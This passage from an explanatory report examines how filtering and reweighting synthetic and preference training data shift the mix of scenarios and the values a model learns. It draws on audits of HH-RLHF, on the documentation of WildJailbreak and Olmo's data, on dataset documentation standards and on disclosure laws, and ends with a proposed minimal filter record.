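The same problem can occur inside a category that looks well covered. Suppose half of the 3,000 conflicts are mild and half are severe, and the judge keeps 570 mild ones and 30 severe ones. A weight of 2.4 on all 600 brings conflicts back to 30% of the training set, but 95% of those conflicts are mild. Restoring the severe ones to their original share would require a weight of 24 on each. The effective sample size would then fall to about 1,100, and the model might memorize the 30 severe scenarios.

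In such cases the developer needs new data. Bringing conflicts back to 30% without weights would take 1,200 more conflict scenarios, which means generating 6,000 more candidates at the judge's current keep rate. If the judge still rejects severe conflicts, nearly all the additions will be mild. Changing the judge's instructions or having a model rewrite the rejected scenarios is likely to work better.

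#### Choosing a target

Restoring the original mix makes sense only if that mix was a good one. Pages in African American English made up 0.07% of C4 after blocklist filtering. The removal rates imply that their share beforehand was only about 0.11%, so even a perfect correction for the filter would leave them almost as rare.

Model-written scenarios have the same problem, because their mix reflects the generator's habits and the examples in its prompt. If a generator puts a lighthouse in half of its stories, that doesn't mean half of the training stories should have one. OpenAI described its weights as correcting only for the filter, not for biases already in the data.

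For training, the developer should therefore choose target shares separately. These might reflect how common each situation is in real use, with a larger share for rare situations in which a mistake would do serious harm. Each situation's weight is then its target share divided by its current share. If the target for conflicts is 10%, the remaining conflicts get a weight of 0.8, even though the filter had already removed most of them.

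### Auditing a finished data set

Researchers outside a company usually see only the final data, without the rejected candidates. They can describe what the data contains but can't tell how much filtering shaped it. Three published audits examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data, using different approaches.

#### Counting values

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) set out to count the values in such data. They searched nine journals in philosophy and related fields for papers on human values and sorted the results into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF. Before starting, they all labeled the same 200 texts and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement).

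| Category | Share of the 6,501 texts |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

The team trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other data sets. One was OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, which contains answers to questions that a model researched online. The other was a version of Alpaca with responses from GPT-4.

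| Category | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Information seeking | 31.7% | 31.8% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Justice and rights | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Justice and rights account for about 8 texts in WebGPT and 88 in Alpaca. Obi and colleagues argue that so few examples cannot cover the many forms these values take.

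The two HH-RLHF columns are nearly identical, which suggests that the method mostly measures what users ask about. A question about where to get a flu shot counts as information seeking whichever answer the rater preferred. The classifier also used at most 128 tokens of each text, so in a long conversation it probably never reached the final response, where the preferred and rejected versions differ. *Value Imprint* is therefore better evidence about the mix of scenarios than about what the preference labels reward.

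The classifier was about 80% accurate, and people who checked 500 of its labels agreed with 84% of them. It did worst on empathy and well-being, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.63 and 0.65.

Obi and colleagues did not train a model on any of this data, and they acknowledge that an uneven mix need not make a model worse. A small share can also amount to many texts. The 1.8% of preferred texts in HH-RLHF that are about justice and rights number roughly 3,000.

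#### Comparing a preference model before and after

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) asked instead what a preference model learns from the data. They used two versions of a small open model, one trained with HH-RLHF and one without. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each text for 19 features. Two, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets. The model might learn to reward the other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, by accident.

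A regression then estimated how much each feature adds to a text's score, with the other features and the prompt held constant. Before training on HH-RLHF, harmlessness lowered a text's score by 0.85 points. Afterward it raised the score by 2.09 points, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence added 1.40 points before training and 0.81 afterward. The training therefore moved the model in the intended direction on average.

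It was much less successful on individual pairs. The model's agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%, so in 26% of the pairs it had trained on, it still favored the response that people had rejected. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label when it had a preference.

| When the preference model agreed with the human label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label |
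|---|---|---|
| Before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Neither before nor after | 18% | 34% |

When the preference model disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too. Some of those labels may be mistakes, and Revel and colleagues found pairs in which the rejected response was more harmless or more eloquent than the chosen one. But the two models may also share a bias that the raters did not have. A curator who dropped every pair where the preference model and the raters disagreed would remove a quarter of this data set without knowing whether the labels were wrong or the models were biased.

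In 73% of the pairs from HH-RLHF, GPT-4 Turbo rated neither response as better on the target features. A model may therefore learn little about helpfulness or harm from many of these pairs. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that the two responses usually take the same stance.

The scores were also somewhat sensitive to style. When another model reworded about 1% of the data without changing its meaning, agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a mismatch were 13% higher for pairs in which the preferred response had become less positive in tone.

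The main weakness of *SEAL* is that it depends on a model's labels, some of which changed when a different model did the labeling. It also requires someone to list the features in advance, so it can miss any that nobody thought of.

#### Separating what data can measure from what people prefer

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a data set's measurable preferences (the ways its paired responses differ) from its expressed preferences (the differences that predict the raters' choices). It does not use a fixed list of preferences.

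1. The team converts each response to an embedding and subtracts one embedding in the pair from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder breaks these differences into 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The team drops descriptions that don't predict the feature on other pairs.
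4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant.

The first three steps don't use the raters' choices, so a developer can run them before paying anyone to rate the responses. These steps showed a clear difference between two data sets whose raters had received the same instructions. In PRISM, which collected responses from 21 models, paired responses often differed in tone or in whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote deliberately varied responses, the pairs differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned the environment.

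The fourth step found preferences that conflict across data sets. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of these refusals were appropriate, and the winning answer was often unsafe. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who merges the two data sets trains on contradictory labels.

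Expressed preferences are easy to misread. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically left or center. The team read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A preference model could still learn to penalize the subject even where it is relevant.

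The features capture much, but not all, of what drives raters' choices. They improved on guessing about two thirds as much as a full preference model did. In Community Alignment, raters' written explanations of their choices matched at least one of the pair's active features 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The team excluded questions with objectively correct answers. The results are also correlations, so a feature that predicts choices may not be what raters cared about.

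The method also compares only the two responses in a pair, so it cannot detect missing kinds of scenarios. A count of scenarios like the one in *Value Imprint* can, but it doesn't show which answers raters reward. A thorough audit would therefore need both.

#### Acting on an audit

Movva and colleagues then tested a correction. They found the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of them, so that the refusal became the preferred response. A preference model trained on the original labels chose the safe answer in 8.9% of the safety questions on a standard benchmark, where guessing would score 25%. A model trained with 1,000 labels reversed scored 46.2%, and scores on the benchmark's other subjects did not change significantly. The prompts and responses stayed the same, so the new labels caused the improvement. The team did not train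 a language model with the corrected preference model.

Bhalla and colleagues compared ways to stop a model from learning habits such as heavy use of bold text, tables and emojis from the Olmo preference data. Two of the most effective were removing the words or symbols that showed the habit and subtracting a penalty from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y),

where s measures how strongly response y shows the habit and λ sets the size of the penalty. Both brought the habits back to roughly their earlier level, generally with little loss of accuracy on other tasks. In a separate test, the team planted traits in the data on purpose. Removing individual words worked less well for broad traits such as overconfidence, which do not depend on particular words.

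### Training with and without the filter

An audit can show that filtering changed the data, but not whether it changed the model's values. Some studies try to predict such changes from the data alone, with mixed results so far. The decisive test is to train one model with the filter and another without it, then compare their values.

For example, OpenAI compared two copies of GLIDE, and it used the same design to test deduplication. Removing near-duplicates deleted almost a quarter of the images, including some that differed in meaningful ways, such as pictures of the same clock at different times of day. OpenAI worried that this would hurt the model, but people slightly preferred the pictures from the model trained on the smaller set.

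If one model is trained on all 10,000 candidate scenarios and another on the 4,800 that passed the filter, the amount of data differs as well as the selection. The filter also changes both the share of each kind of scenario and which examples of each kind remain. Four training sets of equal size can separate these effects.

| Training set of 4,800 scenarios | Share of conflicts |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all candidates | 30% |
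| Random sample with 600 conflicts and 4,200 others | 12.5% |
| Scenarios that passed the filter | 12.5% |
| Scenarios that passed the filter, with weights of 2.4 and 0.8 | 30% after weighting |

Comparing the two random samples shows the effect of the mix, and comparing the filtered set with the random sample that has the same mix shows the effect of which examples passed the filter. If the weighted set gives the same result as the random sample of all candidates, reweighting has corrected the skew.

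Each training run should use the same starting model, training settings and method of writing responses. The same teacher has to answer the rejected scenarios under the same instructions, because Google DeepMind found that swapping the teacher's responses can change a model's behavior even when the prompts stay fixed. A second filter that removes bad responses would shift the mix again, so it is better to replace or rewrite those responses.

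The developer should choose the tests of the model's expressed values before looking at the results, include situations unlike the training scenarios, and count refusals separately. If two models each answer 1,000 independent questions and take a given position about half the time, a difference of less than 4 or 5 percentage points between them could be due to chance. Differences between training runs add to this uncertainty, so each training set needs several runs.

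Testing a filter on a small model first can save compute. Ye and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to search for data sets with unexpected side effects, then trained five other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on each data set. The side effect appeared in all five models in 72% of cases, but in only 53% for the data sets whose effects were hardest to predict by reading them. Some effects did not reappear even when the team trained on the same data again. A filter that looks harmless on a small model should therefore still be tested on the model the developer plans to release.

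## What data set documentation records about filtering

Outsiders can usually judge a filter only from what its developer recorded. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard forms for documenting data sets. Each includes questions about selection, but none includes an explicit question about how many items of each kind a filter removed.

### Questions about selection

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took their idea from electronics, where a datasheet describes how each component behaves. Several of their questions bear on filtering:

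- "Does the dataset contain all possible instances or is it a sample" from a larger set? If the sample is not representative, creators should explain why.
- If it is a sample, "what was the sampling strategy"?
- Did the creators clean or process the data, for example by removing instances?
- Did they save the raw data as well, and is the software they used available?

The question about raw data matters most here because the answer shows whether the rejected candidates still exist. Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also oppose automating the process because they want creators to think about their choices while writing.

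*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a similar document for language data. The first item in the document asks creators to state which texts they chose and why. One of the paper's examples is a collection of tweets labeled for hate speech. Its curators gathered search terms from feminist Facebook groups, added others by intuition, and collected more tweets from some people who used the terms often. A reader of this description can guess that the collection will miss hate speech that uses other words.

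The updated instructions in *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021) are more specific about filters. Creators should name each filter, give the reason for it, describe the technical steps in order, and state whether the raw data is included. For synthetic text, they should also report the demographics of the people whose writing trained the generator, if available. For a model trained on much of the web, those demographics could only be a rough guess. The generator's name and prompt would be more useful to someone studying model-written scenarios.

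*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a template developed at Google that has separate boxes for selection, inclusion and exclusion criteria. The template also calls for charts of the data before and after some cleaning steps, such as handling missing values. Comparing the data before and after filtering in the same way would reveal a selection effect.

The Google team tested the template on 22 data sets and found that people often filled it in badly. Some copied a finished card for a similar data set and left inaccurate answers in place. Others wrote "N/A" when they were unsure, so readers who wanted to know whether information was proprietary or unknown couldn't tell. Teams also struggled to document older versions of a data set because people had forgotten why they made certain choices.

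*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still advises organizations to admit a training data set to their registry only if it has a datasheet.

### What four data sets disclose

The table compares Anthropic's red-team data with three newer data sets. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, a synthetic safety data set. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its open models, describes Dolci Think SFT and Dolci Think DPO, which helped train the versions of Olmo that reason in writing before answering. Dolci Think SFT contains example responses, and Dolci Think DPO contains preference data.

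| Data set | Generator of scenarios | Instructions to generator | Filter's rule | Keep rates | Rejected items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-team data | Crowdworkers | Described | Types of personal information listed | Not reported | Not released |
| WildJailbreak | GPT-4 and Mixtral | Partly described | Steps described, using an in-house classifier | Not reported for training data | Not described |
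| Dolci Think DPO | Earlier data sets, listed with counts | Depends on the earlier data set | Described | Not reported | Not described |
| Dolci Think SFT | Earlier data sets, listed with counts | Depends on the earlier data set | Described, with links to most scripts | Reported by source and stage | Partly recoverable by rerunning the scripts |

#### WildJailbreak

GPT-4 wrote 50,050 direct harmful requests across 13 risk categories, guided by five hand-collected examples per category. It also wrote 50,050 harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones. GPT-4 and Mixtral then rewrote both kinds in the style of jailbreaks. After filtering, 82,728 harmful rewrites and 78,706 harmless ones remained. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses.

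Readers can't work out the keep rates from these totals. The two identical figures of 50,050 suggest that the team cut the data to a chosen size, which would hide any difference in how many prompts of each kind passed.

The team trained the harm classifier on about 16,000 prompts that GPT-4 had judged four times under different instructions. For most of this set, the team kept only prompts on which all four judgments agreed, so the classifier saw few borderline cases, which are the hardest for a filter to decide.

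The same classifier filtered both sets of jailbreak-style prompts. It removed low-risk prompts from the harmful set and kept only low-risk prompts in the harmless set. If it wrongly rated some kind of dangerous request as low-risk, it would remove those requests from the examples of refusal and could let them into the examples of helpful answers.

Including harmless prompts in the training data made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests. A model trained on all four kinds of prompt refused 1.6% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, while one trained without the harmless kinds refused 54.4%.

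The team disclosed more about its test set. It started with about 12,000 harmful candidates, kept those that succeeded against at least one of several weaker models, and ended up with 2,000.

#### Olmo's preference data

For each prompt in Dolci Think DPO, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred response and a much smaller one wrote the rejected response. No judge compared the two responses. A reader who knows this can expect a model trained on the data to learn whatever distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one, including any difference in values.

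Ai2 filtered only the preferred responses, for instance to remove mentions of other AI developers. It left the rejected responses unfiltered because their mistakes might provide a useful contrast. If the filter leaves these mentions only in rejected responses, the model can learn to avoid them. Ai2 probably welcomes that effect, but a filter on political or moral content would work in the same way.

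#### Olmo's SFT data

Dolci Think SFT has the most complete record of the four. Ai2 reports the share of prompts it removed from each of 13 sources at each stage. The table shows the totals for two collections of real users' prompts from WildChat and for three safety data sets.

| Source | Before filtering | After filtering | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, used in an earlier project | 57,407 | 45,917 | 80% |
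| WildChat, new | 74,997 | 36,417 | 49% |
| CoCoNot | 10,460 | 10,227 | 98% |
| WildGuardMix | 38,794 | 38,315 | 99% |
| WildJailbreak | 41,420 | 41,100 | 99% |

Among these five sources, filtering raised the safety data sets' share from 41% to 52%. Most of the loss from WildChat came at a single stage, which for chat data removed items tagged as unsafe. Ai2 therefore seems to have dropped many unsafe requests from real users while keeping nearly all the prompts from data sets built for safety training. This isn't certain, because Ai2 also removed off-topic WildChat prompts, such as requests for images, and doesn't say at which stage.

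A keep rate also doesn't account for other filters applied to the same data. Ai2 kept 99% of the WildJailbreak prompts, but these had already passed WildJailbreak's own filters, whose keep rates are unknown. Bender and Friedman recommend including the data statements of any source data sets, which would help readers trace such gaps.

Some of the listed removals don't match the final counts. For Aya, a multilingual source, the listed stages should have removed about 7% of the prompts, but the final count is only 0.3% lower. A set of instruction-following prompts shrank by more than half, although its listed stages removed less than 2%. Ai2 describes elsewhere a check that each response obeyed the instructions, and this is probably the missing stage.

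The most relevant omission is how Ai2 identified political values. Ai2 says that it filtered out reasoning with too many Chinese characters or with "Chinese political values". The appendix explains that the first rule removes responses that are at least 5% Chinese characters, but it doesn't explain the second rule. Readers therefore can't tell which political views the filter removed, or whether it treated other countries' views the same way.

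The counts also show the effect of a later filter. Before training the larger model, Ai2 removed irrelevant prompts, along with responses in which the model identified itself as something other than Olmo. The whole data set shrank by only 0.6%, but CoCoNot, which is meant to teach models when to decline, shrank by 6.6%. Removing requests for photos as irrelevant may have deleted some useful examples, since a model that produces only text should decline them.

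Detailed records also let other researchers build on the work. Tice and colleagues followed the published Olmo recipe to post-train their own models on 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs, but left out reinforcement learning.

### Reviews of many data sets

These four data sets come from well-resourced teams that published long papers, so they may be better documented than most. Broader reviews have mostly examined other questions. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a systematic review of open safety data sets, found that most came from academia. It also found that developers' published safety evaluations used only a small fraction of them, and that the choice varied widely between developers. Outsiders can therefore learn little from open data sets about what commercial models were trained or tested on.

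The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where training data comes from, audited more than 1,800 text data sets in 2023. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the license for over 70% of them and often listed the wrong license for others. Records of filtering are probably even less complete, because a license is simpler to record than the share of examples a filter kept, and creators have a legal reason to record it.

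### What frontier developers disclose

When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to create several kinds of synthetic training data, including scenarios, responses and rankings of responses. Anthropic can use this data to train later models, so any bias Claude has could affect how their training scenarios are written, answered and selected.

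Anthropic's system cards contain much less about filtering. They mention methods such as deduplication and classification, but not the filtering rules or the share of data kept. Its research reports give more detail. The one on the difficult-advice experiments describes each step of the pipeline and includes a randomly chosen example. Google DeepMind is similarly specific about how it taught Gemini positive traits. But neither company says what share of the candidates its filters removed. These reports also cover experiments, which may differ from the training of released models.

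A company can disclose more without publishing the images, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2. OpenAI reported the overall share of images removed, the change in how often captions mentioned women and men, and the correction it applied.

### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission released a template for it in July 2025. The template covers every stage of training, including alignment. In it, providers state whether they used synthetic data and which models generated it. The questions about processing focus on copyright and illegal content. Providers may describe other processing, but they don't have to report a filter's prompt, what share of scenarios it kept or how it changed the mix of scenarios.

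This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned or modified it and for what purpose. They must also disclose whether they used synthetic data generation, but they need not explain why. A developer could comply by stating that it used synthetic data and filtered it for quality, from which an auditor would learn almost nothing about how the developer chose what to keep.

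### Reasons for withholding details

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Rejected red-team prompts may contain working attacks, and the exact prompt of a harm filter could help someone write data that passes it. Pushkarna and colleagues warn that too much transparency can make a system vulnerable to adversaries. Gebru and colleagues note that a datasheet can accidentally reveal proprietary information and expose its creators to legal risk.

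Publishing scenarios can also make them less reliable as tests, because a model that has trained on them may do well only because it has seen them before. The Olmo team found complete validation or test sets in some of its data sources, and removing the overlap lowered scores on several benchmarks. But the model did better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, after the team removed the leaked copies, even though the data had contained the whole set.

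These reasons mostly apply to the text of scenarios and prompts. Publishing how much a filter kept, such as 20% of one kind of scenario and 60% of another, gives an attacker little help and can't contaminate a test. A competitor might learn something about a company's priorities from these figures, but much less than from the data itself. Bender and colleagues recommend publishing a data statement even when the data must stay private.

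Auditors can assess a filter's decisions only by reading some of the text it rejected. A developer could give them confidential access to a random sample of that text and to the exact filter prompt. If the developer withholds something from the public, it should say so. Otherwise, readers may assume it was never recorded.

### A minimal filter record

The table shows a possible short record for the earlier example, in which a judge kept 4,800 of 10,000 scenarios. The model names, the scoring rule and the correction are invented. "Conflicts" are scenarios in which a user's wishes conflict with a rule.

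| Field | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter acted on | Scenarios, before any model wrote responses | Public |
| Generator | Model A, version 3; full prompt saved | Name public, prompt for auditors |
| Curator | Model B, version 1; full prompt saved | Name public, prompt for auditors |
| Rule | Keep scenarios that score at least 4 out of 5 for realism | Public |
| Target mix | None set | Public |
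| Candidates | 3,000 conflicts and 7,000 others | Public |
| Kept | 600 conflicts (20%) and 4,200 others (60%) | Public |
| Share of conflicts | 30% before filtering, 12.5% after | Public |
| Possible coverage gap | Only 30 of 1,500 severe conflicts kept | Public |
| Rejected scenarios | All 5,200 saved | Auditors |
| Check of rejected scenarios | 200 read; 46 of 92 conflicts and 11 of 108 others were realistic | Results public, text for auditors |
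| Correction | Judge's prompt revised; 2,400 rejected conflicts to be judged again | Public |
| Effect on expressed values | Not tested | Public |

Saving most of these entries takes little work if the developer does it while the filter runs. Labeling the scenarios by kind and reading a sample of the rejected ones take longer, but without them the record would show only that 48% of the scenarios passed.

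The target mix may be the most useful entry for the developer. Writing "none set" before filtering would prompt someone to decide how many conflicts the training set should contain, instead of leaving that to the judge.

A pipeline with several filters needs a separate record for each one, including any filter on responses. The number of items leaving one filter should match the number entering the next. Checking this would have revealed the errors in Ai2's figures.
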